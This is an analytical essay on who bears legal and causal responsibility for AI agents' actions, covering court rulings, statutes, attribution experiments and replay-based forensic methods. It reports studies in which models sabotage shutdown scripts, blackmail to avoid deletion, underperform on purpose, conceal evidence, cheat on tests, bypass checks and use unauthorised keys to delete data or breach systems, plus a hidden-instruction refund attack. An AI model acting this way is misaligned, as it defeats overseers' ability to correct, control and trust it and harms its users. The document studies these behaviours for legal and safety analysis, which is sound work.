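Copyright courts have faced a similar question about who makes a copy when a machine responds to a user. In the 1995 *Netcom* case, a user posted material to an online newsgroup and the network's computers copied it automatically. The court did not treat Netcom, which ran some of those computers, as the copier. In *Aereo* (2014), the company's equipment also responded automatically when a subscriber chose a television programme, but the Supreme Court held that Aereo itself was performing the programme. internetcases reconciles the two cases by asking how specifically the person defined the objective, and whether the company had built its system to produce the result that creates liability.

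In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the regional court in Munich decided in November 2025 whether users or the developer were responsible for a language model's outputs. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, had used simple prompts to obtain the lyrics of well-known songs from ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that users who typed such prompts were responsible for the outputs. The court held OpenAI responsible because the company had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and determined the models' architecture, so the models largely determined the outputs. The ruling was open to appeal when issued.

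The Munich and Ninth Circuit courts applied different laws, so their rulings don't contradict each other, but they relied on different facts to identify the source. The Munich court gave weight to where the content came from, and a short request for a song contains almost none of its lyrics. This is the informational sense of "came from", probably the one that technical evidence can address most directly. The case would be harder if a user pasted most of a song into the prompt and asked for the rest. The court's reasoning is also hard to apply to agents, because their harmful acts often combine a trained habit with a key or file path that the model found during the run.

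### Autonomy as an excuse

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

So a developer can still argue that a careless prompt caused the harm, and a user can still blame a defective design. AB 316 doesn't determine which of them should pay, but it does affect how a user could present interpretability evidence. "I asked for a staging fix, and the agent chose to delete the volume" closely resembles the defence that the statute bars. To be useful in California, a finding that the agent introduced a choice would have to support a claim about a person or company, for example that the developer released a model with a known tendency to use other people's keys.

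Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, takes a similar view of autonomy. According to Hennis, he made the remarks about audit trails on 25 September 2026 at a Reuters event in Austin, where he also resisted describing agents as actors that "break loose" with wills of their own. Ferguson argued that when a tool carries out an order, people don't normally treat the tool as the problem. Reuters took this to be aimed at the developers who instruct agents, while Hennis applies it to whoever gave the instruction, which is often the business using the agent. The remarks are not legally binding, and Ferguson didn't distinguish in them between an agent's goals and its means. An audit trail may show that an agent was pursuing its instructions throughout without showing that those instructions required the step that caused the damage.

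Even if everyone accepts that agents are tools, it can remain unsettled who is liable for what they do. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which surprised their developers. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also breached other organisations during testing, and that nobody could yet say who was liable.

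OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test itself, so it was developer, deployer and user at once, with no outside user to share the blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to supply when an agent acts on its own. If the agent is only a tool, liability depends on a person having intended the access, and the published accounts suggest that nobody at OpenAI did. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

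That is probably too pessimistic about civil claims. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was negligent in containing the test, and negligence does not require intent to break in. Evidence about the source of the action could matter whether a claim requires intent or only negligence. Intent would be much easier to prove if the test instructions had entailed attacking outside systems. If the instructions had excluded such attacks, a negligence claim would depend on whether OpenAI should have expected its agents to ignore them.

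Some lawmakers want to change when developers are liable. Stanciuc describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make a developer liable for failing to reasonably restrict its models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under a rule like Trahan's, a victim would have less need to prove exactly what the developer did wrong, though the developer might still want to recover part of the cost from a careless user.

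### Finding the departure in the record

Yao sorts the stages of a run into three categories to find where it went beyond the user's authority. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply. In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, as in the Davos case, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. Yao compares these cases to hiring an independent contractor or relying on a professional. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its intermediate goals or makes unvetted tool calls without checking with the user.

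Yao applies a rule from employment law to drift. An employer is generally liable for an employee's minor detours but not for a "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job to pursue their own ends. Because nobody can sue the agent, Yao adds strict product liability, which can make the company that supplied the agent bear the loss. Based on the published accounts, the PocketOS run looks like collaboration until the credential error and like drift once the agent used a key from an unrelated file.

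The proposal has a practical advantage because a judge can read a log more easily than an attribution graph. But it needs a complete log, and PocketOS's log is not public. Finding the departure also doesn't explain why it happened, so choosing between the developer and the deployer may still require the kind of technical evidence that Yao hopes to avoid.

### Records and explanations under the EU AI Act

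The EU's AI Act will later require some of these records for high-risk systems. The Act assigns duties by role. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS would be a "deployer", the Act's term for anyone who uses a system under their own authority. Anysphere, which sold the coding agent under its own name, would be a "provider". Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and most coding agents would fall outside that list.

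Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system listed in Annex III for a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reports that this right has applied since 2 August 2026. But Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 deferred the duties to keep automatic logs and technical documentation for Annex III systems from that date to 2 December 2027. The recital explaining the deferral cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

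For 16 months, then, a rejected job applicant can demand an explanation from an employer even though the Act doesn't require the employer's software supplier to build in the logging that could support one. Even after 2027, the logs may not be enough, because Mahale points out that nobody has established what they must contain for an investigator to work out the cause of an agent's decision. Article 86 also gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, and it doesn't require the deployer to explain how much of the result came from its own instructions and how much from the developer's training.

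### How lay people divide causation

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and in some countries jurors make them. Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, to test how people apply common sense to AI systems. Nearly 700 participants from the UK and the US read a short story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts and people lost money. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome.

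In the second experiment, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the user had specified. The average causality ratings were:

| What the user specified | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both the goal (make money) and the means (hacking) | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Only the goal | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| Neither | 48.0 | 78.1 |

The large change came when the AI system chose the means, and the user's blame rating also fell, from 87 to 50. Whether the system also chose the goal made no significant difference. So people seem to care a great deal about whether an instruction included the harmful act, which is close to the distinction between entailed actions and introduced choices. The ratings in each row add up to well over 100, so participants weren't dividing a fixed total.

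They also judged humans more harshly than machines in the same position. When an AI system in the story asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, the person's causality rating was above 90 and the AI system's was below 30.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In the version where the user had specified only the goal, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI system. Compared with the earlier experiment, the AI system's ratings hardly changed, but the user's fell significantly, even though the user had left the system unsupervised. Because the story gave the developer an obvious fault, the result doesn't show that people blame developers merely for building a system.

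Changing how the AI system was described had a similar effect. In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the system as a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user specified only the goal, the user's causality rating was 25 with this description, compared with 51 when the story described a single system. A user's lawyer would therefore have good reason to describe the agent's components in detail, while a developer's lawyer would have good reason to call the whole agent "the AI".

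Participants responded to short stories that stated outright what each party had done. They didn't deliberate or hear opposing experts, as jurors in a trial might. The results suggest how people would assign responsibility if they knew whether the user had asked for the harmful act, but they don't show whether technical evidence could convince people that the user had or hadn't asked for it.

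## Changing the instruction to see whether the action changes

To find out whether an instruction made a difference, an investigator can edit it, run the same agent again and count how often the action occurs. Let u be the original instruction and u′ the edited one, and keep the weights θ and the system prompt s fixed. The effect of the edit on an action a is then

Δ = Pr[a | u, s, θ] − Pr[a | u′, s, θ]

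For model Y in the earlier example, replacing the careless instruction with the careful one gives a Δ of 57 percentage points. A different careful instruction would give a different figure.

### How many runs it takes

An agent's output is partly random, so a single rerun provides almost no evidence. If the action never occurs in n runs, the usual 95% upper limit on its true rate p is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. That limit is about 10% for 30 runs, 3% for 100, and 0.3% for 1,000.

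Thirty runs are enough to detect a large effect. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 responses per prompt edit to explain thousands of model behaviours, and found that tools for reading a model's activations didn't help predict the results. But if a deletion happens in one run out of 500, an investigator needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Small differences also take many runs to detect. An 80% chance of telling a 3% rate from a 2% rate requires about 3,800 runs of each instruction.

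These rates describe new runs, while a dispute is usually about one run that has already happened. A large Δ is still useful evidence about that run. The careful instruction would have prevented at least 57 of every 60 deletions by model Y, so the chance that it would have prevented any particular one is at least 95%. If the two rates were 2% and 1%, the same reasoning would guarantee only a 50% chance.

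Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, go after the particular run directly. Software can choose each token by adding a random number U(v) to the log-probability of every candidate v and taking the largest sum:

next token = argmax over v of [ log P(v) + U(v) ]

If the system running an agent saves the random numbers used to choose each token, an investigator can change the instruction and replay the run with the same numbers. Farzaneh and colleagues tried this with a small language model that configured a simulated mobile network. They also had to infer the random conditions in the network from the record. Their predictions of data speeds under the edited instruction had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run. For an incident involving a closed model, this would work only if the provider had kept the random numbers. The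 result also depends on the sampling method, because two methods can give every token the same probability and still produce different results when a particular run is replayed with a changed instruction.

### Keeping everything else the same

The formula assumes that the model stays fixed, which an outsider can't easily guarantee. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that providers can update a model silently or route requests to a different one. Someone who can see only inputs and outputs can save transcripts, timestamps and the version name, but has no standard way to prove which model produced the outputs. Running the original and edited instructions over the same period in random order partly solves this problem. Any difference then comes from the wording, but the model tested may be newer than the one in the incident.

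Changing only one thing in a piece of text is also harder than it looks. A sentence forbidding deletion, for example, may give the agent the idea of deleting something. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating bad behaviour by models, describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction never mentioned blackmail, and a reader could easily have thought it unimportant.

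A careful investigator would try several wordings of each edit and add a control edit of similar length that is unrelated to the action. If the control changes how often the agent takes the action as much as the real edit does, the wording targeted by the real edit probably didn't matter.

### Shutdown resistance

The best-documented dispute over this kind of test is about whether models resist being shut down. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple arithmetic problems to solve through a command line. Partway through, the models received a message saying that the machine would shut down if they asked for the next problem. A model could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on.

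*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script to finish their problems. Some models did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rates varied with the strength, clarity and position of that instruction. Surprisingly, models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

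Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar environment in which the company's interpretability team changed the prompt step by step. It ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Prompt didn't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to comply | 84% |
| Prompt put the shutdown instruction above all others | 100% |
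| Same, and the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original prompt, but the shutdown came after the task was complete | 100% |

This measure is stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. In the first row, a model that tried to save its answers before the shutdown counts as a failure, so not all of the other 93% were sabotage. The clarified prompts also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which showed no resistance in 500 runs. When Gemini didn't comply despite the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. The team concluded that unclear priorities explained the behaviour better than a survival drive.

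That seems right about survival, but the edit that produced the 100% changed two things. It ranked the instructions, and it also told the model to keep calling the command for the next problem. The team had noticed that the model sometimes issued no command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from better directions for complying. Gemini also noticed that the setting was artificial. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the warning, it raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

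Palisade had meanwhile tested its own clarified prompts, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried those prompts in its environment and confirmed that they worked less well than its own. Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models have a survival drive, and they agreed that a push to complete the task explains much of the behaviour. But they said that DeepMind's exact wording had not eliminated resistance in every model they tried. They also argued that there are so many possible prompts that someone who searches can always find one that removes a given behaviour, so it matters how hard each side searched. They said they found the resistance on about their second attempt.

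Such searching matters a great deal in litigation because a developer could try hundreds of instructions and present the one that prevented the harm, and a user could do the same to find one that didn't. A fair test would require both sides to choose their edits before anyone sees a result, or at least to disclose every edit they tried.

In a small replication, a participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, ran Palisade's published code on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4%, and in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of 3%. The replication also changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so it confirms that the combined changes work on this model but doesn't show which of them were needed.

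### Why the choice was open, and how the model made it

In the DeepMind experiments, two instructions conflicted, and Gemini could have resolved the conflict by stopping. It usually looked for a way to keep its work instead, because of how its training had shaped it to handle such conflicts. The ambiguous instruction explains why Gemini had a choice, but not which option it chose, so the results don't show that the resistance came from whoever wrote the prompt.

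The prompt wasn't always very ambiguous either. The baseline prompt in the BlueDot replication told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". A competent reader would take this to exclude sabotage, so the sabotage was an introduced choice, even though a more emphatic prompt prevented it. Calling the sentence "ambiguous" describes how o4-mini treated it rather than what it meant.

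One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that explicit instructions may outweigh the model's reasoning that it can't finish its work if someone turns it off, even though the model still reasons that way. Another commenter replied that the results require only this narrow reasoning about the current task, not a general habit of self-preservation. The critic answered that the narrow reasoning is the worry, because it applies to almost any task. Their disagreement matters little for attribution, because on both accounts the model contributed something that the prompt didn't supply.

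Newer experiments measure both contributions. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into records of coding work and checked whether seven models obeyed. In the main set of 63,000 tests, a model could verify a digital signature showing that the request came from its operator. In a smaller set it had no way to tell a real request from an attacker's. The rates at which four of the models failed to stop on command-line tasks were:

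| Model | Could verify the request | Could not verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |

The differences across each row show that unclear authority accounts for much of the disobedience. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because verification came with a named operator and a reminder, and the smaller set tested fewer points in each task. In the last column, the requests were equally uncertain for every model, yet Qwen ignored them about twelve times as often as Gemini did, so the uncertainty can't explain that gap. Comparing models is a separate method with its own problems, but even this simple comparison shows that ambiguous instructions don't fully explain the disobedience.

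Some models also continued after the uncertainty had gone. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had verified the request. Kimi K3 was clearly told to terminate because it had nearly used up its token budget, but it treated the instruction as a deadline and wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget".

But stopping isn't always the right response. Biyani and colleagues also hid requests to stop in files and query results that the models read while working. A good agent should ignore these requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Claude Fable 5 in one. A user could cite Fable's 23% as evidence of a defect, and Anthropic could reply that the same caution protects users from attackers. We can't settle this from the rates alone, because the answer also depends on what a competent agent should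 do with a request it can't verify.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) also found that surroundings matter, since goal conflicts and threats to the model make unsanctioned behaviour more frequent. None of this establishes that future systems will be hard to turn off, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this claim needs much more empirical evidence. A dispute over a past incident depends on the narrower question of how the model involved behaved with the text it was given.

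### Investigating a model's motives

*Model Incrimination* (2026) turns prompt edits into a general method for deciding whether worrying behaviour reflects bad intent or something benign, such as confusion. Its team, which now calls this work model forensics, built six environments in which models act badly for unclear reasons. They read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then test each one by changing the prompt or environment and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Because nobody knows the true reason for an action, they look for agreement between independent experiments.

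The best example of a mistaken reading comes from a maths test given to DeepSeek R1. The model found a document saying that its developers would make it unlearn its skills if it scored above 50%, and it then underperformed on purpose. Its reasoning suggested that it had taken the document as a request to do badly, although the behaviour looks like self-protection. After a sentence was added saying that the goal was to measure its maximum ability, it still underperformed in 35% of runs. More thorough changes reduced this to 6%. An investigator who had stopped after the first edit would have wrongly rejected confusion as the explanation, because that edit hadn't removed it.

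In another test, R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself supposedly admitted making an evaluation too easy in order to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the note in 47% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead. Other models showed a much smaller drop. The investigators concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own earlier decision.

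*Why did my model do that?*, by Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, describes a case with several causes. The user asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to make a funding email as compelling as possible. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and the model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files reduced this to 35%, and only a combination of edits brought it to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden made almost no difference by itself, but it cut the rate from 19% to 3% once other reasons for the warning had been removed. A strong cause can hide a weaker one, so testing edits one at a time can miss a real influence. The rate also depended on the recipient. The model disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs and to a landlord in 11%,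 which suggests concern for people with money at stake.

In another environment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by asking a program that gave unreliable answers, but in 77% of runs it read the number from a file instead. Calling the task a casual game instead of an assessment lowered this to 57%, but the new wording also led the model to look for a hidden trick. That probably made cheating more likely, so the 20-point drop may understate how much the assessment wording mattered. The model cheated far more often when its early reasoning focused on the rules and the grading.

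*Model Incrimination* tests Kimi K2 Thinking for laziness on an ordinary coding job. The user asked the model to install an automatic check on a code library and then submit the change, but the check blocked the submission because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs the model worked around the check, contrary to its instructions, often after remarking on how much work the fixes would take. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors when asked about the situation from outside, but it never did. The paper concludes that the model is disposed towards less effort. It also reports that reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

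The team couldn't determine whether Kimi believed it was acting against the user's wishes. They let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting it to choose the narrow review more often after cheating if it had this belief. It didn't, but this is only weak evidence that Kimi lacked the belief. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges, the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up what it had knowingly done.

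That unresolved question may not be the important one in a dispute between user and developer. The same post calls a bad action "misalignment" if the system knew it violated the user's intent, and a "mistake" if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. Kimi's workaround was an introduced choice in either case, because the instructions excluded it. If a developer proves that its model was confused, that rebuts a charge of bad intent but doesn't show that the user asked for the action.

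### Applying the test to the deleted volume

An investigator could run these tests on the PocketOS deletion if they had the original instruction, the standing rules, a copy of the files and a stand-in for Railway that deletes no real data. The disputed action would again be "deleting a storage volume without asking". A run that finished the task using the key from the unrelated file probably wouldn't count as competent.

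| Change to the instruction | Would support entailment | Would support an introduced choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every competent run deletes a volume | A competent run does not |
| Reword it, keeping the meaning | Competent runs delete under every wording | Competent runs delete under one wording but not another |
| Remove any words that might call for a deletion | Deletions fall from nearly every run to almost none | Deletions continue at the same rate |
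| Forbid deletion without permission | The agent reports that it can't finish | The agent finishes without deleting, or deletes anyway |
| Substitute an unrelated task with the same credential error | Deletions stop | Deletions continue |

The rewording test follows from the definition of entailment. Two instructions with the same meaning have the same set of competent solutions, so they must entail the same actions. If the agent deletes a volume when told to "fix" staging but not when told to "repair" it, something other than the instruction's meaning caused the difference. The last row is weaker evidence, especially for entailment. Deletions could stop just because the new task gave the agent no reason to touch a volume.

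The parties would probably argue most about the edit that adds a prohibition. If the deletions stopped once the instruction forbade them, Anthropic could say that PocketOS might have prevented the loss by adding one sentence. That could matter for comparative fault, but it wouldn't show that the original instruction called for a deletion. Similarly, DeepMind's clarified prompt doesn't show that Palisade's prompt called for sabotage.

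PocketOS needs only one competent run without a deletion to prove its case. Measuring how much a better instruction would have helped could take far more runs. If the original instruction leads to a deletion in one run out of 500 and a careful one halves that rate, an investigator would need about 23,500 runs with each instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

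## Reconstructing and replaying a run

To explain the disputed run, an investigator has to recover what the agent read, wrote and did. With a good enough record, they can also restart the run partway through and find out which step mattered.

### What survives on disk

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. They installed it on a virtual machine and saved a copy of the whole disk. Then they performed one action at a time, saving another copy after each, and compared consecutive copies to find the files each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They also read OpenClaw's source code to work out what the files meant. An examiner can use the resulting catalogue of files to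 find the same ones on a real computer, although it covers only one version of a program that changes quickly.

The session transcripts are the most useful files. Each one records a conversation in order, including the user's messages, whatever reasoning the model's provider returned, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Identifiers link each call to its result. Telegram messages also carry the sender's name and account number. If someone deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of erasing it. But each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs that are more than 24 hours old.

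Text labeled "user" in a transcript wasn't always typed by a person. When the main agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, the instruction it writes appears in the subagent's transcript under that label. OpenClaw can also start work on a schedule. A scheduled action has no user message just before it, but the user may have asked for the schedule weeks earlier.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each significant action back through the transcript to a user message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. The examiner then puts the action into one of four classes. It is "directly instructed" if the user asked for it, "interpretively derived" if it came from the agent's interpretation of an unclear request, "autonomously initiated" if the agent started it unasked, and "indeterminate" if the evidence is inconclusive.

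These classes don't match the distinction between entailed actions and introduced choices. Entering payment details to book a flight is an entailed action, but an examiner might call that step "interpretively derived" because the user never mentioned it. Heyneman's Davos sponsorship might get the same label, even though no reasonable reading of the request entailed it. The "indeterminate" class is valuable because the question of where an action came from sometimes has no definite answer. But Gruber and Hilgert describe the whole exercise as interpretation. They didn't measure how often two examiners would classify an action the same way, a figure that Premise 3 of the argument requires.

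The biggest gap in OpenClaw's records is the exact text the model read before each action. OpenClaw assembles this text from standing instructions, files about the agent and the user, memory notes and the recent conversation, but doesn't keep a copy. It sometimes keeps a list of the files it inserted, though the list may reflect only the latest state. An examiner can recover some of the content from the transcript, which includes the text of any file the agent read or edited. If the user changed a memory file by hand, the transcript won't show it. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces older conversation with a summary, so the transcript may still contain an instruction that was no longer in the model's input.

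The agent's output depends on the weights θ, the system prompt s, the instruction u and the history h. The transcript usually provides u and much of h, but not all of s. The deployer often writes s, so an examiner may not be able to rule out the deployer as the source of the action.

### Why the same request can leave different traces

Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a note to a file that it checks periodically. They attribute the variation to the model's random sampling, small differences in the text assembled for the model as memory and files change, and outside services that return different responses at different times. Configuration files and folder layouts were the same each time, while the reasoning, the choice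 of tools and the agent's own notes varied. So someone may have asked for a reminder even if there is no scheduled job, and an incident may have happened even if investigators can't reproduce it.

Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee repeatable output. At a "temperature" of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but which token that is can change between runs. Mahale cites a measurement by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The outputs differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the arithmetic is rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and all the later tokens may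 change as a result. With software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical, but changing the processor or software version can still change the output.

An investigator should therefore first replay the run unchanged and count how often the agent repeats its recorded actions. Mahale proposes reporting only effects at least as large as the variation in these unchanged replays.

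### Redrawing one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents open-source software that restarts a recorded run at a chosen step. It treats the run as a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the earlier ones:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here s₀ is the text the agent started from, each a is an action that the model draws at random given everything so far, each o is the tool's result, and y is a score for the outcome between 0 and 1. The investigator changes one variable and lets the agent continue from there. There are five possible changes:

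- draw the action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
- edit the earlier text
- switch to another model from that step onwards

Shah uses the redraw to find the step that caused an outcome. The software keeps everything before step k unchanged, draws the action at k again, and lets the agent finish the job. It repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with the original.

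Shah's example is a customer support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issued the refund, but the agent had already decided on it. If resampling the decision led to a refund in only 30% of continuations, while resampling the tool call with the decision already in the record led to one in 99%, that would suggest the refund depended more on the decision than on the tool call.

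But redrawing the lookup would also give about 30% even if the lookup had no influence, because the agent gets another chance to make the decision. So the size of an effect alone can't identify the cause. Shah addresses this with the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Redrawing any later step doesn't detectably improve the run's outcome.

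Shah uses the Shapley value to split the credit when two steps cause a failure only in combination. In a test with a known answer, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and each did so with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Fixing both steps at their bad actions raised the chance of a bad outcome from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91, so the exact answer was 0.455 for each step. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for an irrelevant third step. Splitting the credit equally between the two steps is a convention about fairness, as it was between the instruction and the model.

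Shah tested the software on small artificial cases like this one, where the right answer was known in advance. That is a sensible first test, but it doesn't establish how well the method works on a real agent that takes dozens of steps. The demonstrations also used simulated tools, to avoid issuing real refunds repeatedly.

### A four-step chain

Mahale shows that even in a very simple run, two reasonable ways of replaying it can give different answers. Each step in the chain takes the value 0 or 1:

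- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1, the retrieval, is a coin flip that affects the outcome.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3, the execution, copies the retrieval with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is y = w × (retrieval) + (1 − w) × (execution), with w = 0.5. In the run under investigation, the four steps had the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y = 1.

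Suppose the investigator redraws a step and gives every later step fresh random numbers, as Shah does. Redrawing step 0 also reruns the retrieval and the execution. Each then averages 0.5, so y averages 0.5 and step 0's effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same result. Redrawing either of the last two steps leaves the retrieval at 1, and the execution averages 0.9, so y averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and the effect is −0.05.

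Now suppose the later steps reuse the random numbers from the original run. If the investigator redraws step 0, the retrieval and the execution come out as before and y doesn't change. If the investigator redraws the retrieval, half the time it becomes 0, the execution copies it, and y falls to 0. The average of y is 0.5, so the effect is still −0.50.

| Step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness |
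|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 (execution) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, a step that did nothing gets the same score as the decisive one, and Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain. Reusing the original randomness separates them here, but it fails on the one run in ten where the execution does the opposite of the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval was 1 and the execution 0, so that y = 0.5. If the retrieval changes to 0 and the random number stays the same, the execution becomes 1 and y is still 0.5. The decisive step then gets an effect of exactly zero, like the steps that did nothing.

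The cancellation is exact only because w is 0.5. With w = 0.6, the retrieval's effect on such a run would be −0.10, compared with −0.50 on an ordinary run, so an investigator could still badly underestimate the effect. The investigator can detect the problem by keeping the original execution fixed and redrawing only the retrieval. This measures the retrieval's direct effect, whose size is 0.25 on these runs. But it may require combining a changed retrieval with an execution that the agent would rarely have chosen after it.

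The share of a step's effect that passed through later steps can exceed 100% when the direct and indirect effects oppose each other. Mahale had planned to use this share in an experiment before noticing the problem. Suppose an agent retrieves a document that supports approving a loan but also causes a later check to raise a flag. In Mahale's numerical version, the direct effect is −0.10 and the indirect effect is +0.40, so the total effect is +0.30 and the indirect "share" is 133%.

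### Committing the outcome and making the difference

Mahale ran Shah's point-of-commitment rule on 60 random runs of the chain, and it selected the execution every time. A rule that chose the step with the largest effect under the original randomness selected the retrieval in 52 of the 60.

Both answers are correct. The execution was the last step at which the outcome could still have changed, because there was a 10% chance that it would not copy the retrieval. The retrieval made the larger difference, because the execution usually copied it. An expert who testifies that a certain step "caused" the harm therefore has to say which kind of step the test identifies. A host like Railway might care about the last moment at which a confirmation prompt could have stopped a deletion, while a user might care about when the agent first chose to delete something.

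The point of commitment also depends on how many replays the investigator runs. In the run above, an investigator with too few replays to distinguish an effect of 0.05 from zero would select the retrieval under the same rule. Two careful analysts could therefore select different steps from the same record, which is a problem for premise 3 unless they agree on the number of replays beforehand.

Redrawing compares the model only with itself, which is a more serious limitation in a dispute between user and developer. If q is 1, the execution always copies the retrieval, so every redraw gives the same action and the execution's measured effect is zero. Similarly, if training had made a model certain to take unauthorised keys whenever it met a credential error, redrawing that step would show no effect, even though such a firm habit would be the best reason to trace the harm to the developer. Mahale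 recommends reporting how often the redrawn action changed, because a measured effect of zero is uninformative if the action never changed.

### What the record has to hold

Mahale lists what a company would have to record for anyone to make these calculations later. Both kinds of replay need:

- the order of the steps, and which earlier output each step used
- the type of each step, because an investigator can safely repeat a model call but not necessarily a bank transfer
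- the full input and output of each step
- a fixed rule for scoring the outcome that doesn't itself rely on a model
- the exact model version, and the hardware and software that ran it
- a label for each tool stating whether it is safe to run again
- whatever each tool read from the outside world, and when
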